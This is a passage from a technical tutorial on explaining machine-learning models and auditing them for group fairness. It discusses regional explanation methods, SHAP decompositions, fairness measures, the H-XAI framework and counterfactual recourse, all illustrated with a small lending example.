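1. Draw the individual curve of one feature for every case, and shift each curve up or down so that its average height is zero. Only the shapes then differ.
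2. Add up the squared distances between the curves and their average.
3. Try splits of the cases on every other feature, and keep the one that makes the total for the two groups smallest.
4. Repeat within each group until further splits no longer help much.

They proved that the total in step 2 depends only on interactions. The total is 0 for the lending score, so the method would never split the applicants. For the multiplying model, a single split on x₂ reduces the total to 0.

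REPID was tested on simulated data in which the slope of one feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two others. The average slope is 4, which matches none of these. REPID found both interacting features and reduced the disagreement between the curves by 97.5%, and the first split accounted for 83.5 points of that. For a model of Titanic survival, the PDP fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. The regional plots showed that this was mostly a pattern among men in the middle and lower classes. Women who were in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare had high predicted survival at any age. The splits removed only 64% of the disagreement in this model, so the groups still contained people whose curves differed.

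REPID handles one feature at a time, so an analyst who examines ten features may divide the same people in ten different ways. GADGET, from the 2023 paper, finds one set of groups for several features and also works with SHAP dependence plots.

In a fairness test of GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on scores from COMPAS, an American tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 3,373 African-American and white defendants. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the disagreement between curves. The differences by race and sex were small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many, but larger in the other two groups. An auditor who saw only the average might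 have called the differences minor. The result applies to a model that imitates COMPAS, not to the commercial tool itself.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest method of this kind, which treats the earlier ones as special cases. It looks for groups in which two explanations agree even though they disagree about the whole dataset. On a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, it compared the individual curves with the PDP. One split left 30% of the original disagreement, two levels of splits left 12%, and three left 4%. The most useful splits were by working day and hour, since people ride at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

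Three levels of splits can produce up to eight groups, each with its own set of plots. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If an effect changes gradually, describing it may take many groups, and their plots are then hardly easier to read than the individual curves.

### One decomposition behind both explanations

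A different repair is to write the model itself as a sum:

prediction = average + main effect of each feature + interactions of pairs + interactions of three + …

Statisticians call this a *functional decomposition*. Each term depends only on its own features, so a main effect is a curve and the interaction of a pair is a surface. For the lending score it is:

37 + 12 × (income − 3) − (debt − 6) + 2 × (years − 3.5)

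There are no interaction terms. The multiplying model is the opposite case, with a single interaction term, x₁ × x₂, and nothing else.

A model can be split into such terms in many ways, so a rule is needed to fix one. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, found a rule under which the terms yield both kinds of explanation:

- PDP of a feature = average + its main effect
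- SHAP value of a feature = its main effect + 1/2 of each interaction of two features that includes it + 1/3 of each interaction of three, and so on

This explains the results for the multiplying model. Its main effects are zero, so the PDPs are flat, and each feature's SHAP value is half of the interaction. The full decomposition is also a global explanation in the strict sense, because it determines the local explanation of every case.

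The same formula shows how a SHAP value can mislead about a single person. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + x₂ + 2 × x₁ × x₂, with two standardised features whose correlation is 0.3. For someone with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 because its main effect of +0.4 and its share of the interaction, −0.4, cancel out. That person would wrongly conclude that x₁ played no part in their result.

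Cancellation also affects global SHAP importance, because it averages SHAP values in which the effects have already offset one another. Hiabu and colleagues propose adding up the sizes of the individual terms instead, or reporting an importance for each term. They tried the second approach on a model with four features, in which x₁ has only a main effect, x₂ and x₄ act only through interactions, and x₃ does both. Global SHAP importance rated x₁ and x₃ as equally important, but the importances of the separate terms showed that the two features work quite differently.

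In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved that ways of filling in the unknown features correspond one-to-one with decompositions of the model. So one cannot tell from a single case's SHAP values whether the model adds up its features' effects or combines the features in complicated ways. If the model has no interactions, SHAP values recover each feature's effect exactly.

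The same paper defines a series of explanations between plain SHAP values and the full decomposition, which an analyst can extend to pairs of features, groups of three, and so on. The number of possible sets grows quickly, and ten features already form 1,024, counting the empty one. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a full explanation of one bike-rental prediction contained 751 non-zero values. Plain SHAP gave only ten, but it puzzlingly listed winter as a reason for high demand and a medium temperature as a reason against it. Xu and colleagues' method, which groups only the features that interact strongly in a given case, attributed the high demand to a dry day that was warm for winter, and to a Saturday with little wind. This is probably the most useful of the three explanations for a person affected by a decision, although the groups can differ from one person to the next.

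High-order interactions are also hard to measure. With enough samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate an interaction of three features precisely, but they could only detect that an interaction of seven features existed, because a precise estimate would have taken prohibitively many samples. Interactions are easier to measure in models built from shallow decision trees, because a tree that uses three features cannot contain an interaction of four. Hiabu and colleagues compute the decomposition exactly for such models. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an algorithm for estimating the partial dependence functions for all sets of features, from which an analyst can extract SHAP values and the decomposition with little extra computation.

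A decomposition can also be used to change a model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries in which men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour paid one unit, and men received 20 more for being men. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.79. Retraining the model without sex as an input did not narrow the gap, because the model could infer sex from the hours. When they deleted every term that involved sex from the original model, the gap fell to 10.57, close to the 10 units justified by the difference in hours.

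Deleting the terms for the protected attribute works only if the model has such terms. The lending score has none, so the gap between groups A and B would remain. This approach also assumes that a gap due to hours is acceptable, which is a legal or moral question that the decomposition cannot settle.

### Importance for the prediction and importance for accuracy

Global SHAP importance measures how far a feature moves the predictions. It does not use the actual outcomes, so a feature that makes the model worse can still rank high.

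Suppose that the eight applicants' true creditworthiness depended only on income and debt, and that years at address were irrelevant:

true value = 12 × income − debt + 7

The lender's score would then miss the true value by 2 × (years − 3.5) for each applicant, and the average squared error would be 30. If the lender counted everyone as having 3.5 years at their address, the error would be 0. The global SHAP importance of years at address would still be 5, because the lender's model would not have changed.

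SAGE, a method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, uses the Shapley formula to divide the model's reduction in error among its features, instead of dividing up one prediction. Permutation importance, which the football analysts used in their last step, also measures the effect on error, but it counts each interaction in full for every feature involved, whereas SAGE splits it among them.

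Accuracy-based importance can vary between groups of cases just as effects do, and GRANITE can also search for groups that differ in this way. In the bike-rental model, it found large differences between working days in 2011 and working days in 2012 in how much the features mattered for accuracy. *Regional Explanations* (2026) criticises the local methods themselves. In tests where the truly relevant features were known, SHAP-type values and LIME could pick out the wrong ones even when the features were independent and the estimates exact. The paper proposes dividing the cases into similar regions and measuring how much the error rises in each region without a feature. This method assumes that the model is roughly additive within each region, and the paper describes choosing the regions as a key remaining challenge.

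The SHAP importance of 5 therefore helps answer the regulator's second question, about which features the model relies on most, but the ninth question, about repayment, needs a measure based on error.

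## Testing whether a model treats groups differently

The regulator first asked whether the lender approves group A more often than group B. It does, approving 75% of group A and 25% of group B. That gap alone does not make the model unfair, because there are several ways to compare the groups, and a model can pass one and fail another.

### Measures of group fairness

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the main measures. *Demographic parity* requires the model's output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Auditors usually check the weaker condition that the groups have the same average score or approval rate. *Equalised odds* requires independence only among people with the same actual outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and so must people who would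 default.

The lending model fails demographic parity. Whether it satisfies equalised odds depends on who would repay, and the application data don't show that. The table compares two possibilities for the same eight decisions.

| Who would repay | Good payers approved, A | Good payers approved, B | Defaulters approved, A | Defaulters approved, B | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants 1, 3 and 4 in both groups | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | fails |
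| Only A1, A3, A4 and B3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | holds |

In the second row the lender makes no mistakes, but its approval rates still differ by 50 percentage points. If the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect model fails demographic parity.

A third measure, *conditional demographic parity*, compares only people who are alike on features the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for a decision. If those features are income and debt, the model fails, because A1 got a loan and B1 did not. If years at address is also legitimate, there is nobody to compare, because everyone in group A has lived at their address longer than anyone in group B.

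The answer also depends on which output the regulator looks at. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 40 to 30, it would approve three of the four applicants in each group and the gap in approvals would disappear, but the average scores would still be 42 for group A and 32 for group B. No one can therefore say whether the model is fair without specifying the measure, the output and the people to compare.

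With so few applicants, a gap could also arise by chance. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives margins of error for measures of this kind, which let an auditor limit how often they mistakenly report unfairness.

### Splitting the gap by feature

Once the regulator has chosen a measure, an analyst can use SHAP values to find where the gap between groups comes from, because the values are in the same units as the model's output and add up to it. The analyst computes SHAP values for everyone, averages each feature's values within each group, and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. The differences add up to the gap in average output. Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors, proposed this method in a 2020 workshop paper, and SHAP's documentation explains it in *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*.

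| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, average SHAP value | 0 | 0 | +5 | 42 |
| Group B, average SHAP value | 0 | 0 | −5 | 32 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

All 10 points of the gap come from years at address. Income ranked first in global SHAP importance, at 6, but it adds nothing to the gap because both groups have the same incomes. A global importance ranking is therefore a poor guide to the cause of a group difference, because it measures how much a feature separates applicants from one another, regardless of group.

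The split changes slightly if the analyst explains the decisions instead of the scores. SHAP attributes 45.8 points of the 50-point gap in approvals to years at address, 2.1 to income and 2.1 to debt. The groups still have identical incomes and debts, but the features interact at the cut-off, and SHAP assigns part of those interactions to income and debt. An auditor who saw 2.1 points for income might look for an income difference that does not exist.

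Begley and colleagues reach the same split in another way. They multiply each person's prediction by a weight before computing the Shapley values:

- for one group, 1 ÷ (the group's share of the population)
- for the other, −1 ÷ (the group's share of the population)

Averaged over everyone, the resulting values add up to the difference between the groups' average predictions. For demographic parity, they match the numbers from subtracting group averages, because the weight is constant within a group. The method extends to other measures by changing only the weights and the set of people to average over. For equalised odds, the analyst does the calculation separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. If applicants 1, 3 and 4 in both groups would repay, their average scores differ by 11.3 points between the groups, and years at address again accounts for all of it. The later *Shapley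 meets Rawls* (2026) first applies the Shapley formula with the groups as the players to test whether a fairness measure holds, and then attributes any gap to features.

### What the split can miss

An easier test would be whether the model gives any weight to the protected attribute. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) treats demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for that attribute. The lending model would pass automatically, because group membership is not one of its inputs.

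Begley and colleagues showed the problem on a real dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict high earnings from the Adult census data, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when a person's sex changed. The penalty reduced the Shapley value of sex to zero. But the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two versions agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. Marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) now accounted for larger shares of the gap. Both are *proxies*, meaning permitted features that carry information about a protected attribute. Years at address is a proxy in the lending example.

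From this, Begley and colleagues conclude that a developer can move the unfairness from one feature to another but cannot hide it, because the shares always add up to the gap. This holds for gaps in averages, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example where averages miss a difference between groups. Suppose a model computes x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and people are in the first group if their two features are equal and in the second if they differ. Everyone in the first group scores 0, while half of the second group score 1 and the other half −1. The average score is 0 in both groups, and so is the average SHAP value of each feature. With a cut-off of 1, the lender would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

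Conversely, groups can have equal averages even when features push their predictions in opposite directions. In one of SHAP's simulations, the records understated women's job history, which raised their predicted risk, and missed some of their defaults, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out on average, so men and women showed no measurable difference in average predicted risk, but splitting the difference by feature showed both effects. The missed defaults affected the model through a feature that recorded purchases of a certain brand, so women who did not buy that brand got a worse score than they should have.

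*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, equal treatment, which compares the full distributions of the groups' SHAP values instead of only their averages. This comparison would detect the opposing effects in SHAP's simulation, since each changes one feature's values. Testing one feature at a time would still miss the x₁ − x₂ example, where each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups and only their combination differs.

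### A separate curve for each group

The split shows that years at address produces the gap, but not whether the model applies the same rule to both groups. For that, the analyst can draw a partial dependence plot for each group, averaging only that group's individual curves. For years at address, the two lines are:

- group A: 30 + 2 × years
- group B: 30 + 2 × years

The two groups' lines for years at address coincide. Each year adds 2 points in either group, and no gap in average scores remains once the years are equal. The lines for income are parallel but 10 points apart, at 6 + 12 × income for group A and −4 + 12 × income for group B. The equal slopes mean that income raises the score by the same amount in both groups. The 10-point gap comes from years at address, which the plot does not set to the same value for everyone.

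Lines with different slopes would suggest, but not prove, that the model uses group membership. If the model includes an interaction between income and debt, the slopes could differ simply because one group has more debt.

The curves also don't show how common each value is. Group A's applicants have spent four to eight years at their addresses and group B's zero to two, so at every point on the shared line, at least one group has no members. This is harmless for a simple formula, but a flexible model might behave erratically where it had no data, so an auditor should mark on each line the range where the group's members lie.

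### Why an identical rule may still be unfair

The formula has no term for the group and the curves coincide, so the lender could now argue that it treats everyone alike. But applying the same rule to everyone can still disadvantage one group without a good reason, which is roughly what American law calls *disparate impact*. To judge whether that is happening here, the regulator has to know why group B has shorter stays and whether a short stay makes someone a worse borrower.

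SHAP can split the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups among the input features, but the split reveals little about why a feature differs between the groups. In one of SHAP's simulations, 10,000 invented borrowers have a true risk of default unrelated to sex, but the records understate some women's incomes by up to $30,000. The model then rates women as riskier, and the split correctly attributes this to reported income. The split would look much the same if women really did earn less. An error in the records can be corrected, but if the difference is real, the lender has to decide what to do about it.

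A feature can also bring an error from other data into a model's predictions. In another simulation, the records missed some of the women's past defaults. This created no gap between men's and women's predicted risks when none of the model's four features was related to sex. When the model was also given the purchase score for the brand, which was related to sex, it reproduced the error and predicted lower risks for women than for men. The split attributed the gap to the purchase score, although the score was accurate.

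SHAP's documentation suggests telling the two kinds of error apart by retraining a copy of the model with sex as an additional input. In the simulation with errors in both job history and defaults, the purchase score's share of the gap moved to sex, while job history's share stayed the same. The copy should be used only for diagnosis, not for decisions. The method would probably fail in the lending example, where years at address perfectly separates the groups and eight applicants are too few to distinguish its effect from that of group membership.

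*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that a split by feature ignores how the features cause one another. Group B might have shorter stays because landlords turn its members away, or because many of them are young. The split would assign 10 points to years at address in both cases. The overview describes a method, FACTS, that instead divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome, which requires the analyst to know those paths.

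To check what would happen if the lender dropped the feature, the regulator can give every applicant the average of 3.5 years. The scores in each group would then be 38, 26, 45 and 39, and the lender would approve only A3 and B3. The gap in approvals would close, but only because the lender would reject A1 and A4. If applicants 1, 3 and 4 in both groups would repay, the lender would approve two of these six instead of four. A lower cut-off could restore the lost loans without reopening the gap, because the scores within each pair would still be equal.

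### H-XAI, a framework that joins the steps

Most of the tools so far come from separate papers. In *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)*, Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava (2025, revised January 2026) combine group tests with SHAP values, partial dependence plots and counterfactuals in one framework. They treat explanation as a series of questions and build on Miller's proposal to let people test hypotheses. In their main example, they explain a logistic regression and a random forest trained on the German Credit data, which hold 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants and a label of good or bad risk.

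The group tests use a causal diagram with three parts. The *treatment* is the input whose effect someone wants to know, here the amount of credit. The *outcome* is the model's prediction of good or bad risk. The *protected attributes* are age and a feature that combines sex with marital status. Arrows run from the treatment to the outcome, and from the protected attributes to both. The protected attributes are therefore *confounders*, common causes that can make the treatment's effect seem larger or smaller than it is. If older people borrow more and the model favours older people, larger loans will seem to have a more favourable effect on the prediction than they do.

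Three measures follow from the diagram.

**Weighted rejection score (WRS).** This measures whether outcomes differ between groups. For every pair of groups, a t-test checks whether the average outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, at three levels of confidence. The score is a weighted count of the tests that find a difference:

WRS = 1 × (pairs that differ at 95%) + 0.8 × (pairs that differ at 75%) + 0.6 × (pairs that differ at 60%)

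**Average treatment effect (ATE).** This measures how far the average outcome moves when the analyst sets the treatment to one value for everyone rather than another:

ATE = | E[O | do(T = i)] − E[O | do(T = 0)] |

Here O is the outcome, T is the treatment and E is an average. The term *do* means that the analyst sets the value of T instead of selecting people who already have it. *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, 2026), a set of slides for a doctoral defence, gives the example of the average change in predicted risk if everyone's income were $10,000 instead of $5,000.

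**Deconfounded impact estimate (DIE).** This measures how much the protected attributes distort the effect of the treatment. The paper's appendix defines it as

DIE % = | |ATEₒ| − |ATE_g| | × 100

where ATEₒ is the effect before adjusting for the protected attributes and ATE_g the effect afterwards. Suppose that the model approves 70% of small loans and 50% of large ones, a difference of 0.20, and that this shrinks to 0.15 when the analyst compares people of the same age and sex. The DIE is then 5.

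For a treatment with a few categories, the adjustment matches people who were similarly likely to receive it. For a continuous treatment, such as the amount of credit, it uses G-computation. The analyst fits a second model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the protected attributes. The analyst then sets the treatment to one value for everyone, averages the predictions, and repeats this with a second value. The difference between the two averages is the estimated effect.

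A DIE of 5 or a rejection score of 1.4 is hard to interpret without a comparison. H-XAI therefore automatically builds two extra models, one that answers at random and one that is deliberately biased, and ranks the tested models with them. In one example from Lakkaraju's slides, the scores for the influence of a protected attribute were 0 for logistic regression, 1.6 for the random model, 3.9 for a random forest and 4.6 for the biased model. When the question was about the influence of another input, the random forest came first and the random model last. In the credit case study, the random forest was more accurate than the logistic regression but had more confounding bias.

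### The questions of an applicant and a regulator

Lakkaraju and colleagues match each type of question to a method. In terms of the lending example, the main pairings are:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Weighted rejection score |
| Do the protected attributes distort the effect of an input? | Deconfounded impact estimate |
| How much does changing an input change the outcome on average? | Average treatment effect |
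| How does the output vary with one input overall? | Partial dependence plot |
| What contributed to this decision? | SHAP values |
| What small change would reverse this decision? | Counterfactual explanation |

They add that SHAP is sensitive to correlated features and that a counterfactual covers only one outcome, so they recommend combining the methods.

Two of their scenarios show how the combination works. Jack has applied for a loan, and the bank's random forest has classed him as a bad risk. He asks four questions:

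1. The model seems biased in my case. How does it rate for the behaviour one would expect of it? (the deconfounded impact estimate, compared with the random and biased models)
2. How did each factor contribute to my rejection? (SHAP values)
3. What is the smallest change in the loan's duration that would get it approved? (a counterfactual)
4. What is the smallest change in my checking account balance that would do so? (a counterfactual)

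Maya works for a regulator. An applicant has complained that the model is biased by sex and marital status, and she asks:

1. How does the model rate for bias on these attributes?
2. How does the predicted risk change with sex and marital status overall? (an average treatment effect, in place of a partial dependence plot)
3. How does the model treat women compared with men of varying marital status?

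Jack starts with the whole model and ends with his own options, while Maya starts with one person's complaint and ends with subgroups. Her questions establish whether there is a difference and for whom, but not which features produce it. To find that out, she would need the split by feature, which isn't among the framework's methods. The data also can't fully answer her third question, because they have separate categories for men who are single, married or widowed, and divorced or separated, but only one for women who are married, divorced or separated.

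The framework also lets people test a hypothesis directly by estimating how a change to everyone's applications would affect the average predicted creditworthiness. A score of 1 means a good risk and 0 means a bad one.

| Change for every applicant | Effect on average predicted creditworthiness |
|---|---|
| Halve the amount of credit | +0.06 |
| Halve the loan's duration | +0.097 |
| Double the applicant's age | −0.35 |

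Lakkaraju and colleagues read the last result as a possible sign of bias against older applicants.

### Checking the framework's measures

The rejection score is hard to interpret because it is not zero for a fair model. When two groups do not differ at all, a test at 95% confidence still finds a difference 5% of the time, a test at 75% confidence 25% of the time, and a test at 60% confidence 40% of the time. The expected score for one pair of groups is therefore

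1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.49

out of a possible 2.4. For an attribute with five categories, which form ten pairs, chance alone would produce an average score of 4.9.

The example with eight applicants shows that a middling score is weak evidence of a difference between groups. The two groups' scores differ by 10 points on average, which gives a t-value of 1.42. This counts as a difference at 75% and 60% confidence but not at 95%, so the lending model gets 1.4. A model with no group difference would score 1.4 or more a quarter of the time. Comparing against a random model doesn't solve the problem, because that model's score is also a single random draw. With two groups it would be 0 in 60% of cases and 2.4 in 5%. A better baseline would come from shuffling the group labels a few thousand times, recomputing the score each time, and counting how often a shuffled score is at least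 as high as the real one.

The score also measures confidence in a difference, not its size. With 400 applicants in each group and the same spread of scores, gaps of 2 and 10 points would both get the maximum score of 2.4. The regulator should always ask for the gap as well. The paper's pseudocode differs from its text. It lists 70% confidence instead of 75%, and it counts a difference only when the t-value is above the threshold, so it would miss a gap in the opposite direction.

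A larger problem is that the deconfounded impact estimate (DIE) does not measure whether the model disadvantages a group. In the lending example, with income as the treatment and group as the protected attribute, applicants with an income of 3 score 14 points more on average than those with an income of 2. Adjusting for group leaves the difference at 14, because both groups have the same incomes. The DIE is therefore 0, although one group gets three times as many loans. Jack's first question is about bias, and a DIE of 0 could reassure him without answering it.

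The estimate of 14 points for each unit of income depends on the causal diagram, which includes only income, group and score. The lending formula adds 12. The other 2 points arise because the applicants with an income of 2 have slightly more debt and slightly shorter stays, which the diagram leaves out. A partial dependence plot gives the correct 12, since it changes the income and leaves everything else as it is. Lakkaraju and colleagues prefer the average treatment effect to the plot when there are confounders, but that seems wrong for this purpose, because anyone who can run the model can change one input and see the result without estimating it from a handful of variables. A causal diagram is useful for a different question, such as what would happen if a real person's income rose and their debt fell as a result.

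H-XAI's diagram for the credit data includes only the amount of credit, the protected attributes and the risk. It leaves out the other inputs, including the loan's duration. Larger loans probably run for longer, so some of the 0.06 attributed to halving the amount may be an effect of duration. When someone has no diagram, the framework supplies a general one and does not test whether it is right.

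Doubling everyone's age is the least reliable of the three tests. The applicants in the German Credit data are between 19 and 75 years old, so doubling puts more than a quarter of them, everyone over 37, beyond the oldest person in the data. A 60-year-old becomes 120. For these ages, a random forest predicts as it would for the oldest applicants in its training data, while a logistic regression extends its trend indefinitely, so the −0.35 may depend more on the type of model than on how the bank treats older customers. The framework's own diagram also has age as a cause of the credit amount, so an analyst who changes age has to decide whether to change the credit amount too. Adding five years to each age would keep nearly everyone within the range of the data and would be a fairer test of the suspected age bias.

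Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test H-XAI with users and leave this to future work. Lakkaraju's slides summarise a study of the ratings alone, applied to forecasting models. In that study, the ratings made it easier for people to compare how sensitive the models were to disturbed inputs, but only slightly easier to compare how fair they were.

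## Moving from a group difference to individual cases

The group tests traced the gap in scores to years at address, and the regulator next asks about individual applicants. Reading eight applications is easy, but with a hundred thousand the regulator has to pick a few, and how they pick them affects what they find.

### Choosing which cases to open

One option is to compare a matched pair, meaning two people from different groups who have the same values for every feature the regulator accepts as a fair reason for a decision. A1 and B1 are a matched pair because they differ only in their years at address. The weakness is that by choosing what to match on, the regulator decides in advance which features can turn out to be the cause. Matching also leaves out everyone without a counterpart. All eight applicants have one, but with fifty features few people would. A regulator who examines only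 pairs 1 and 4, where the decisions differ, will also overestimate the problem, because the members of pairs 2 and 3 got the same decision.

Cases near the cut-off of 40 show which small differences change a decision. The three applicants closest to it, B3 (42), A1 (43) and A4 (44), all got loans, so the regulator should also take the nearest refusals, B1 (33) and B4 (32). But borderline cases make modest effects look decisive. An extra 8 points would get B1 and B4 their loans, while B2, who is 19 points short, would still be refused.

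The regulator can also group cases by their explanations and open a few from each group. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool for this, built with a New York hospital. The model used the drugs that emergency patients received to predict who would be admitted, so that staff could prepare beds earlier. For each patient, an algorithm deleted drugs from the record, starting with the one that moved the prediction most, until the prediction flipped, and the deleted drugs served as the explanation. The tool grouped patients with the same explanation and showed how many of them the hospital had actually admitted.

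The hospital had admitted 136 of the 185 patients in the group for vancomycin, an antibiotic, and 13 of the 231 in the group for ibuprofen. The largest group was for sodium chloride, the fluid in a drip. The hospital had admitted 99 of its 313 patients, about the same rate as among everyone else, so the drip was a poor basis for a prediction. The individual records showed that the model predicted admission when a patient had other drugs as well as the drip, and discharge when the drip was all they had.

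The team then collected new data that included diagnoses. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random admitted patient above a random discharged one, rose from 0.68 to 0.88. But in the new groups, diagnoses had replaced nearly all the drugs. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly repeating a decision they had already made. The team concluded that the less accurate model was more useful.

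Grouping by explanation favours common explanations. The charts for the first model covered only explanations shared by more than 20 patients, so they included just 2,201 of the 4,784 test patients. A patient with an unusual reason for a bad outcome would not appear. The tool also works only with yes-or-no features, and only when each person has few of them, as with drugs.

The same idea works on the lending example if the regulator sorts applicants by their largest SHAP value and its direction:

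| Largest influence | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Income raises the score | A3, B3 |
| Income lowers the score | A2, B2 |
| Years at address raises the score | A1, A4 |
| Years at address lowers the score | B1, B4 |

The sorting does not use group membership, but the last two rows separate group A from group B completely. That would be a good reason to examine B1 and B4.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, uses an algorithm called *submodular pick* to choose which cases to show. The algorithm weights each feature by the square root of its total influence over all cases. It then repeatedly adds the case whose explanation contributes the most weight from features not yet shown, until it reaches the number of cases a person is willing to read. In an experiment, people recruited online read explanations from two text classifiers and said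 which would work better on new documents. Those who saw the algorithm's picks chose correctly much more often than those who saw random ones.

The lending example shows why this algorithm suits a developer better than an auditor. With SHAP values as the explanations, the weights are 6.9 for income, 6.3 for years at address and 4 for debt. A2 has a non-zero value for each feature, so it covers all three on its own. The algorithm could equally start with A3, B2 or B3, but not with B1, whose SHAP value for income is 0. It counts any feature with a non-zero value as covered, however small the value, and ignores both the direction of the effect and the applicant's group. An auditor could run it separately for the approved and rejected applicants in each group.

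### B1's explanations

The regulator opens B1. Her SHAP values, from the earlier table, are 0 for income, +1 for debt and −5 for years at address.

It would be easy to conclude that the lender rejected B1 because her stay was shorter than average. But with an average stay of 3.5 years she would have scored 38 and still not got the loan. SHAP values explain the distance from the average, and the average applicant is also below the cut-off. To learn what would have got B1 the loan, the regulator needs a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues find one by solving

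min over x′, max over λ:  λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is B1's application, x′ is a changed version of it, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs, 40. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and d measures how far the changed application is from the real one. With a small λ, the best x′ is almost identical to x, despite the penalty. The program therefore solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the new score is close enough to 40.

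The result depends on d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of a value from the median, and then adding up the results. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. Among the eight applicants, the MAD is 0.5 for income, 0.5 for debt and 2.5 for years at address.

| Change to B1's application | New score | Distance |
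|---|---|---|
| Income up by 0.58 | 40 | 1.17 |
| 3.5 more years at the address | 40 | 1.40 |
| Debt cleared | 38 | 10 |

The formula would give the higher income. If d were the ordinary squared distance, it would instead change every feature, raising income by 0.56, lowering debt by 0.05 and adding 0.09 years at the address. That is no use to B1 as advice. Summing the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's MAD, tends to leave most features unchanged.

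### Changes that a person could make

The nearest change is not always one that the affected person could actually make. The literature calls a change that they could make *recourse*.

A counterfactual should be *plausible*, meaning that the changed application resembles real ones. With four and a half years at her address, B1 would look much like A1. With an income of 3.58 and a debt of 5, she would look less like a real applicant, because the only applicants who earn more than 3 have debts of 10. A counterfactual should also be *actionable*, meaning that the applicant can make the change. B1 can't become younger, and her years at the address can grow only by one a year.

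Finally, there should be several counterfactuals that differ from one another, because the lender does not know which change is easiest for her. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built this into a tool called DiCE, which searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once by minimising

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

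The penalty is 0 once a counterfactual is safely past the cut-off, so the search does not push it further than necessary. The diversity of two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE averages the distance over the features, so B1's higher-income and longer-stay counterfactuals are 0.86 apart and have a diversity of 0.71. The user can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or list the features that may change.

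A varied set for B1 could include three options:

- raise her income by 0.58, or about 19%
- stay at the address for another three and a half years
- clear the debt and stay one more year, which gives 36 − 0 + 4 = 40

A lender that looked at one feature at a time would miss the last option and tell her that paying off her debt cannot get her a loan. That option is less plausible, though, because no applicant has a debt below 4.

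Choosing one counterfactual per person can itself be unfair. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two rejected applicants with comparable finances. One is told that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other is told only about adding a co-signer and improving a credit score. This difference could come from the method that generated the advice rather than from the model.

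Mothilal and colleagues point out that DiCE changes features as if they were independent, so it might suggest that someone earn a higher degree and become younger. They filter out such results using rules about which features cause others. They also assume that the model stays the same, but B1 could wait three and a half years and find that the lender has replaced it.

A counterfactual's closeness to the original record often conflicts with its plausibility. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best overall. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, but some were unlike real data. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which learn what realistic records look like, nearly always reversed the prediction and produced plausible counterfactuals, but these were somewhat farther from the original records. DiCE changed the fewest features.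 A lender who wants to give advice should probably favour plausibility, while a regulator who wants to know how close someone came to approval should favour closeness.

### Switching the protected attribute

The obvious way to test fairness in a single case is to change the applicant's group and keep everything else the same. In the lending example, this does not change the model's output for any applicant, because group membership is not an input.

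The test can work when the model uses the attribute directly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the two Black students, the answer included changing their race to white, which shows that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But the researchers warn that a counterfactual that leaves the protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

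Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask a harder question: what would the model have predicted if the person had belonged to the other group all along, with everything that would have followed from it? A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group g, and for any other group g′,

P(Ŷ = y had the group been g | x, g) = P(Ŷ = y had the group been g′ | x, g)

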